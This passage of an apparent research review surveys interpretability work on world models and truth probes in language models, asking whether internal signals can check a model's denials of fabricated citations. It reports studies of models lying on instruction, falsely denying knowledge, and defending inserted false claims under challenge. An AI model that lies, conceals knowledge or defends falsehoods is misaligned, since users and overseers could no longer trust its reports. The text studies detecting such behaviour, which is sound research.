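Here $x$ is a hidden state, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's reading of it, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The researchers changed one square at a time and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had made no difference. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average was 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

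In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at a single layer, and the network had corrected the change by the next layer, probably because it could still draw on the unaltered record of moves. They had to repeat the edit at later layers for it to last.

Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes to find the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that much simpler linear probes also work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision.

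Othello-GPT is also a counterexample to the sceptic's first premise. It can output only the names of squares, so it cannot report the difference between knowledge and invention, yet it has a good model of its small world. But that world has only 64 squares, and the model's training games contained no errors or lies, whereas text from the internet is a much messier source.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

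Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in models trained on ordinary text. They fed the names of 39,585 places around the world into Meta's Llama 2 models, recorded the hidden states, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines. They scored the probes on names that they had kept out of the fitting:

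$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.911 for places across the world, 0.864 for the United States, 0.359 for New York City and 0.835 for the dates of death of historical figures.

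A probe could score well even if the model had no real map. If the model only marked each place's country, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out entire countries when fitting the probes. The average error, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but got their exact positions wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself holds the geography, and they admit that a hierarchy of regional labels could still explain the result.

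There is less evidence that language models use this kind of structure than there is for Othello. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark took one unit that tracked the release dates of artworks, set it to different values, and asked the model to complete sentences about when a song, a film and a book came out. The predicted decade changed in each case. They conjecture that the model uses such structure more widely but say they haven't shown it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted more flexible probes to the same small model, using Gurnee and Tegmark's place and artwork datasets, and recovered continuous surfaces for space and time.

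The low score for New York City may be the most relevant result here. Gurnee and Tegmark expected it, because most of the entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects. Most court decisions are probably similarly obscure. The Varghese citation had the correct form but the wrong details, which is roughly what one would expect from a system with decent information about American courts in general and very little about individual decisions.

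### The taxi map

Vafa and colleagues set out to show that a model can appear to have a map without having one. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some noise, and one from random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

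The main new test from Vafa and colleagues, sequence compression, compares what a network allows after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Any series of turns that is possible after one route is possible after the other, so a network that allows different continuations is treating one place as two. Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turns that it ranked lowest.

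| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Intersections Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest | About 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | About 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the wandering network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much better, so the problem did not look like occasional slips. They found similar incoherence in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved all of their fully specified seating puzzles, which had three people and three chairs, but scored only 0.21 on compression.

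In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the wandering network's internals and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection and most of the streets from the network's hidden states. They also edited the hidden state to indicate an intersection one move from the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct final turn from the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection, and never when they made no edit.

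The network's mistakes came from losing track of its position. It represents 4,516 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can interfere. The network may then propose a turn that exists at that intersection but not at the current one.

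Of the long test rides, 8.5% contained a turn that the street map does not allow. Such a turn is this small world's closest equivalent to a fabricated citation, because it has the same form as a real turn but corresponds to no street. The network that produced these turns had an accurate map and used it, so fabrication alone can't show that a system has no model of reality.

Similarly, a network can fail the compression test even when it has registered the correct intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the hidden states for both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. Yet 94 of those pairs failed the test, because the continuations led the network into the kind of long ride where it gets lost.

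None of this overturns the results for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read few of their intersections, and both networks broke down when detours replaced a tenth of their turns. An accurate map also doesn't make the wandering network reliable. When they artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, that network's compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Having no map and getting lost with a good one may make little difference to a passenger, but they require different repairs.

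### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network carries over to a new task. They trained one on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which leaves out distance.

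*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added. A network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When given only two past positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

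Kepler clearly had a model of the planets, though he described their elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them. The network with the longer context also made better predictions. Its structure corresponds to the shape of orbits and less closely to their cause, so whether it has a "model of reality" depends on which part of reality is meant. These results come from probes, so they are better evidence of the network's structure than of how it uses that structure.

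Vafa and colleagues also found a pattern that may matter more for denials. They took networks that had learned Othello and trained them to draw the board. The drawings were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept the distinctions that affect the next move and blurred others. Beckmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in the taxi network, which could also tell individual intersections apart, so the pattern doesn't rule out a detailed map.

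Learning to predict ordinary text may likewise leave a model poor at distinguishing real citations from invented ones. In court filings and legal articles, nearly every cited case exists, and the sentences after a citation read much the same whichever case it is. Pretraining would then put little pressure on a model to track whether it had invented a case. This extrapolates from toy networks to chatbots, and nobody has tested it directly.

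### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an objection that better probes wouldn't answer. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

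Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. Training text contains only the forms, so they conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

One reply is that text carries more of the world's structure than the story suggests. The way people write about places and colours depends on where the places are and how the colours look. Abdou and colleagues (2021), cited by Li and colleagues, found that the language model BERT arranges colour words in a way that resembles a standard three-dimensional colour space. Llama 2's representation of geography is another example.

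Defenders of the octopus argument can answer that matching structure does not settle what a word refers to, just as turning a map upside down leaves all the distances between its points the same. But a few fixed points may be enough to orient the map. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a handful of examples linking direction words to positions in a grid, and the larger models applied the words correctly in other layouts. An octopus that had learned the right structure might likewise need only a few labelled photographs to work out what its words refer to.

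Another reply is that a speaker can refer to things without direct contact with them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could talk about elms, although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), argue that a language model's words might refer in a similar way, through the history of the words it learned from. If so, the octopus could talk about bears, but this wouldn't enable it to give useful advice about them.

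The argument is also narrower than people often assume, because it covers only systems trained solely to predict text. That premise no longer holds for current assistants, which also learn from human ratings, from images and from whether the code they write runs. Whether this additional training is enough for meaning is open to dispute.

A denial can be informative even if much of this remains unsettled. Suppose the islander asks whether the octopus made something up, and the octopus signals "no" without attaching any meaning to the word. The islander could still learn something from the answer if the octopus sends "no" more often after true messages than after invented ones.

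## Whether models mark statements as true or false internally

The octopus's "no" could be informative only if something inside the octopus differed between its true messages and its invented ones. Researchers can look for such a difference in a language model by training probes on its hidden states. If one direction in the space of hidden states separates true statements from false ones, it is called a truth direction.

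### Building a probe

The simplest truth probe takes four steps.

1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and label them.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the hidden state at its final token, at one chosen layer. Attention lets that position draw on every earlier word.
3. Average the hidden states of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and those of the false statements ($\mu^-$), and subtract the false average from the true one. The result is the direction $\theta$.
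4. Score a new statement by measuring how far its hidden state $x$ lies from the midpoint of the two averages, along that direction.

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = \theta \cdot \left(x - \frac{\mu^+ + \mu^-}{2}\right)$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the hidden states of true statements average (2, 1) and those of false statements average (0, 1). The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new statement with the hidden state (1.7, 0.2) differs from the midpoint by (0.7, −0.8), so its score is 2 × 0.7 + 0 × (−0.8) = 1.4. The score is positive, so the probe labels the statement "true". The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

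Many researchers use logistic regression instead. It gives each number in the hidden state a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as possible.

Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, which may not be truth. If all the true statements and none of the false ones named European cities, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting European cities. High accuracy on statements like those in the training set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, and researchers also need to test it on different kinds of statement.

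### The early probes

Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They relied on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If $p(S)$ is the probability of truth that a probe assigns to a statement $S$, then it should satisfy

$$p(S) + p(\text{not } S) = 1.$$

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes a probe that reads a model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a statement is true. The probe is trained on many pairs of a statement and its negation, so that the two probabilities in each pair add up to as close to 1 as possible. A probe that gave every statement 0.5 would satisfy this condition perfectly, so the training also penalizes indecision. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so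 it could in principle be useful for questions that people can't settle.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labeled statements to train a small neural network to tell true from false based on a language model's hidden states. It was highly accurate on their datasets. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that a single direction in the hidden states is enough to separate true statements from false ones. They also asked a model whether statements were true or false, and found that changing its hidden states along this direction could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

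### Why predicting text might produce the signal

Pretraining data doesn't label sentences as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first falsehood can therefore predict the next claim better.

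Their evidence for this from real text is modest. In the 2,913 news articles they used, annotators had marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "Nobody was hurt" can be a true sentence even though the event it mentions, someone being hurt, did not happen, so the figures don't directly show that false statements cluster.

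Most of their case rests on a toy world. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that notices a wrong first attribute can tell that the second one will be unpredictable. If there are very many possible attributes, noticing this saves an average of

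$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when the network predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer network to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones when 99% of the sequences were true. The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training and at first predicted them confidently whether or not the sequence had begun with a falsehood. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about batch 7,500, roughly when the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false start.

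Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how such a network can compute the signal. After processing "France, Paris", it adds a pattern for the capital it has memorised for France and subtracts a pattern for the capital in the text. It also adds a pattern for the country it has memorised for Paris and subtracts one for the country in the text. If the pair is true, the patterns cancel. If it is false, the squared length of what remains is 4, assuming each pattern has length 1 and different patterns are at right angles. The network then rescales the hidden state to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can read. The rescaling also sharpens the next prediction after a true pair.

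Larger networks trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases. In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. When two false sentences came before a question, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences to the hidden states at one layer tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses their toy mechanism, and they think a truth signal can probably arise in other ways.

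The signal still emerged when 99.9% of the training sequences were true, though it took longer, but it did not emerge when all of them were. A small number of fake cases in legal text might therefore be enough to teach a model to mark them, as long as the text that follows a fake case differs from the text that follows a real one. But the toy network had memorised the correct attribute of every subject and could compare the text with that. A model that invents *Varghese* has no memory of a real case to use for comparison, because the case doesn't exist.

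### Negation, counting and arithmetic

The early probes did not work reliably on negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe tests they ran for an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the accuracy of their probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Accuracy fell this far even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

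The method without labels also failed on sentences rephrased with negations, although its main condition is that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties other than truth satisfy this condition. For example, "true according to a flat-earther" gives 1 to "The Earth is flat" and 0 to "The Earth is not flat".

A probe can even do worse than guessing. In the two-dimensional example, suppose negated statements average (0, 3) when true and (2, 3) when false. The average true one scores 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so the probe labels it false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUC on negated statements was close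 to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

One possible explanation is that the early layers register whether a city and a country go together. Paris and Australia don't, so "Paris is in Australia" is false but "Paris is not in Australia" is true. The cancelling mechanism in the toy network would also get negated statements wrong, because it compares a memorised attribute with the one in the text and can't handle "not".

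Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that models represent truth along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative importance of the two depends on the layer. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the stable direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explained more than the other. Apparently, the model needs several layers to compute the meaning of a negated sentence.

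The Poulis team also made the statements harder to check. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Others were arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements (layers 4 to 10) | Negated city statements | About 0 |
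| One-step sums | City statements, including negated and combined ones | 0.96 |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Counting in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five cities | Counting in a list of five | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |

The score of 0.96 is the best evidence here for a general truth signal, because that probe was trained only on sums and still separated true statements about cities from false ones. The counting results are evidence against one. A probe trained on longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present, but the probe trained on lists of two mostly failed to detect it.

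The poor results on longer sums are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do these sums. If a model can't work out the answer by the end of the sentence, there is no judgment for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, and the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the limits may be different in a large assistant. Still, a truth probe would probably be more useful for a claim about a well-known court case than for o3's modular arithmetic.

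### Truth or agreement with most text

In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the signal in real models as consistency with most of the training examples. On ordinary facts, tracking the majority and tracking the truth give the same result in practice, since most texts get the capital of France right. The results would differ on popular falsehoods, because a signal that tracks the majority should score a myth as true if most texts repeat it.

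Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come close to such a test. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then scored claims that people believed at the time, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After the model was trained on 300 in-character answers, the old errors scored 0.43, while statements accepted then and still true scored 0.86. Training had raised the scores of the old errors by only 0.05, which suggests that they were well above 0 beforehand.

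Old books that assert these errors may have influenced the model. Llama's confidence may also be lower for nineteenth-century physics than for whether Paris is in Australia. But the experiment can't separate truth from majority opinion, because most modern text rejects the aether too. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief.

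Even a clear result on popular myths would need careful interpretation. If a model was trained only on text saying that bats are blind, a high score for the claim could accurately reflect an honest error. A high score would be stronger evidence against the signal as a measure of the model's own judgment if the model could explain, when asked, that bats can see. The signal would then be tracking what people tend to write, and the model's own judgment would have to be represented somewhere else.

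The majority reading also helps little with a newly invented citation. Nobody has written about whether *Varghese* exists, so there is no majority view for the model to match.

### Changes with context

The same statement can get a different score in a different context. Poulis and colleagues cite Stefan Schouten and others (2025), who found that putting a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as non-factual at first and as factual later in the conversation.

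Some of this change is what a belief should show, since a person who learns that a flight was cancelled should change their mind about when it landed. But a long conversation can also lead a model to play a role, and a score that shifts with the role is weaker evidence of what the model would otherwise treat as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing several ways of giving a model a persona. Prompting Llama to act as Darwin changed its answers completely but changed the truth signal much less. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true.

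They also inserted false claims as a model's own statements, then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The emergently misaligned model defended these claims 56% of the time. Models given more thorough character training defended their character's errors 62% of the time, though their internal scores for those errors had risen by only 0.12. The comparison is rough because the two groups of claims were different. Still, a model may firmly defend a false claim even when its internal score for that claim has changed very little.

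Telling a model to lie has a more regular effect. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured the truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B twice, once after telling the model to be honest and once after telling it to lie. The two directions are nearly parallel in the early layers, where true and false statements first separate. They diverge from about layer 9 and are almost opposite by the late layers. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) would become (−2, 0), so a probe fitted to honest answers would label true statements "false" when the model is told to lie.

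Yang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. If they are right, a probe on an earlier layer is closer to what the model has retrieved, and a probe on a late layer is closer to what it is about to say. The rotation also appears when a model is instructed to agree with a user's mistake, and when it describes where an object is from another person's point of view, so it isn't specific to lying.

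To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues took the outputs of individual attention heads (units that each perform one copy of the attention calculation) from runs where the model lied and inserted them into runs where it answered honestly. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answer and also produced the rotation. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the false answer have a common cause, but they do not claim that one produces the other.

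The results were different for hallucinated answers, which the researchers studied using questions that the model got wrong in at least 8 of 10 attempts. The true and false groups were less distinct, and their hidden states formed curves that no single direction separated. This is some of the best evidence so far that lying and confabulation differ inside a model as well as in theory. When the model lies on instruction, its hidden states contain the fact before the reversal, whereas a model that confabulates may have no fact to reverse. It could still carry some other trace of not knowing the answer, but detecting that would require a different kind of probe.

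### When the signal counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that none is enough alone.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things on which the model should have true beliefs. A test should start with simple facts rather than a subject like monetary policy, as it would when working out what a speaker of a foreign language believes. The truth signal easily passes on simple facts about cities, but this doesn't settle whether it represents truth, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth on such facts.

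A probe is coherent if its scores fit together logically. If it gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should score "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" similarly. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this test badly. Probes on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B do much better with negated sentences and with pairs of facts joined by "and".

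Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works for different subjects. The evidence is mixed, since a probe trained on one-step sums works on statements about cities, but a probe for short lists fails on longer ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this criterion as partly practical. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers then couldn't read its beliefs on a new one. Better knowledge of where to look, such as which layer to read for each kind of statement, could restore some uniformity.

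A model uses the representation if it draws on it as a person would draw on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's interventions support the claim that models do this, and so does the Llama 3 experiment in which shifting activations along the truth direction raised the probability of the correct answer. But asking a model to say "true" or "false" is a narrow test, because a direction that only made the word "true" more likely would also pass.

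A better test would check whether changing the representation also changes what the model does in related tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who has to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas. But the right prediction depends on what the model is trying to do, because accurate beliefs are also useful to a model that is trying to deceive.

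Overall, the signal is fairly belief-like for simple facts, and much less so for claims that take several steps to check. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that no probe could test. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. If I am not the head chef of a French restaurant, I make a mistake by believing that I am, but not by imagining it.

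In pretraining, the standard for a model's internal states is how well they help predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate model of the world. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which makes truth part of what the internal states are for. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might also change this. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which may not connect the internal states closely enough to the truth.

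These two accounts can disagree about the same signal. If a truth direction arises in pretraining, as the toy experiments suggest, it could meet the four criteria before truth became its standard. The four criteria seem more useful for predicting whether a model will lie, because models with identical weights behave identically whatever their history. But the argument about standards raises a possible problem for denials. Because the reward for truth is weakest where raters can't check, post-training may have made truth the standard for the model's states about geography but not for those about its own conduct.

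Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$. Ask it "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree ($a$) and all those that disagree ($d$), and ignore the rest:

$$cr(p) = \frac{a}{a + d}$$

If agreement has a probability of 0.3, disagreement 0.1 and evasion 0.6, the strength of belief is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The formula works for any proposition and needs no access to hidden states. But like the multiple-choice test behind the Bullshit Index, it relies on the model's own answers, and checking a denial requires a measure whose result can differ from those answers.

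### Checking denials of sentience

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, built such a check for a different denial, assistants' usual claim that they are not sentient. Post-training may have taught assistants to say this regardless of what they register internally. The researchers asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general, and included negated versions.

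They trained their classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. This creates a problem, because a model normally answers such questions correctly. A classifier could then succeed just by predicting the model's next word. Kaiser and Enderby therefore added cases in which the answer and the truth come apart:

- They repeated the questions with instructions to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", whatever the truth.
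- They asked models whether they had knowledge about things like assembling firearms or making illegal drugs. Post-training gives models a reason to deny this, but the researchers assumed that the true answer was yes.

With no such instruction, Qwen3-32B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 when the questions were about humans and 0.12 when they were about itself. The logistic regression classifier agreed with these answers, giving 0.98 and 0.07. When the model had to answer "Yes" to everything, it did, but the classifier still gave the model's sentience a probability below 0.25.

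The mean-difference probe did worse: its score for the same questions rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, largely following the forced answer. Marks and Tegmark had favoured this kind of probe because logistic regression can pick up other features of the data, but here logistic regression was more accurate. A method that combines a general truth direction with sensitivity to negation had the same weakness as the mean-difference probe. Kaiser and Enderby therefore based their main conclusion on logistic regression.

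To check that the classifier didn't simply agree with the model every time, Kaiser and Enderby also tested it on 100 new questions about the model's knowledge of fraud, hacking and manipulation. When Qwen denied having such knowledge, the classifier gave a probability close to 1 that the denial was false. The same classifier found no comparable conflict in the answers about sentience, so they conclude that there is no clear evidence that those denials are untruthful. Results for Llama and GPT-OSS models were similar.

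This argument depends on the test on forbidden knowledge, which has a possible weakness. The new questions covered different crimes from the training questions but had much the same form ("Is it true that you have knowledge about how...?"). The classifier may have learned that the answer to such questions is usually yes, without detecting anything that the model was concealing. A good control would use the same wording for things the model can't know, such as how a particular user arranged their kitchen this morning. If the classifier gave those a low probability, that would be much stronger evidence that it detects false denials.

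Kaiser and Enderby also apply the four criteria to their own work. They judge that accuracy and use appear to be satisfied, that coherence is partly satisfied, and that uniformity is supported because classifiers trained on general facts gave similar results. The claim about use seems too strong. They point out that the classifier's reading hardly changes when they force the model's answer, but this shows only that the reading is separate from the answer. To show that the model uses the internal state the classifier reads, they would have to change that state and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

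Models sometimes misunderstood the questions. They were surprisingly likely to say that they had senses such as hearing and smell. Llama 3.1 70B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.58 on questions about senses other than sight. Where models wrote out their reasoning, they often took "you" to mean the user. The classifier gave similar values (0.54 for Llama), presumably because the hidden states it read reflected the model's understanding of the question, which a probe can't correct.

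If the classifier does work and the model has understood the question, agreement between the classifier and the denial suggests that the model isn't denying something it internally marks as true, but it doesn't show that the denial is correct. Kaiser and Enderby note that a model can be truthful and still lack accurate knowledge of itself, as people often do. If the training text mostly says that computer programs have no feelings, a model could sincerely deny having any without having examined its own states.

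This method would suit denials of fabrication better in one respect, because an investigator can check whether they are true. The investigator could ask a model whether the cases it had cited were real, look up each case, and compare the results with both the model's answers and the classifier's readings. If the model answered "yes" for a fake case but a well-tested classifier marked that answer as false, that would be good evidence that the model had the information to avoid a false denial.

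Agreement on a fake case would be harder to interpret, because a classifier produces a number even when the hidden states don't encode whether the statement is true. Kaiser and Enderby removed training questions that the model did not answer correctly, so that the classifier would learn from cases where the model knew the answer. When a model invents a citation, it usually doesn't know the answer, and Yang and colleagues found no clear truth direction for a probe to read on questions that Llama reliably got wrong.

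## Whether models register what they do not know

A truth probe has little to detect when a model invents a court case, but the model's lack of knowledge may be detectable separately. People can usually tell at once that they don't know a stranger's phone number, without thinking of a number and checking whether it is right.

### Truth, knowledge and correctness

"This statement is true" is a judgement about a sentence, whoever wrote it. "I know this" is a judgement about a question, and a model could register it before it has produced an answer. "My answer is right" is a judgement about a particular answer the model has given.

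People can have any of these without the others. A student who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true when she reads it. Another might correctly guess Canberra without knowing the answer, and a third might know the answer well but write "Sydney" in a hurry.

A language model might easily have only the truth signal. Most factual text comes from people who knew what they were writing about, so pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at continuing what informed people write but puts less pressure on it to track which facts it could supply itself. The spread of its next-word probabilities is an imperfect guide to ignorance, because the spread can also be wide when the model knows a fact that can be phrased in many ways.

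### Asking a model about its own answers

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used models that had only been pretrained. The models produced two estimates, P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests whether a model can judge its own answers. The model answers a question and is then given a new prompt containing the question and its answer, which asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were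 far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. If five attempts to name the third American president produce Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, the disagreement is evidence that the model was guessing. The benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. A model's own wrong answers are harder for it to detect because it already rates them as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a model normally has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore closer to a model's confidence that a statement is true than to its confidence that its own answer is right.

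P(IK) is meant to measure, before the model answers a question, whether it knows the answer. The researchers generated 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to predict these labels from the question alone. To see whether the result was specific to trivia, they tested the model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on four kinds of task.

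| Test questions | AUC after training on trivia only | AUC after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

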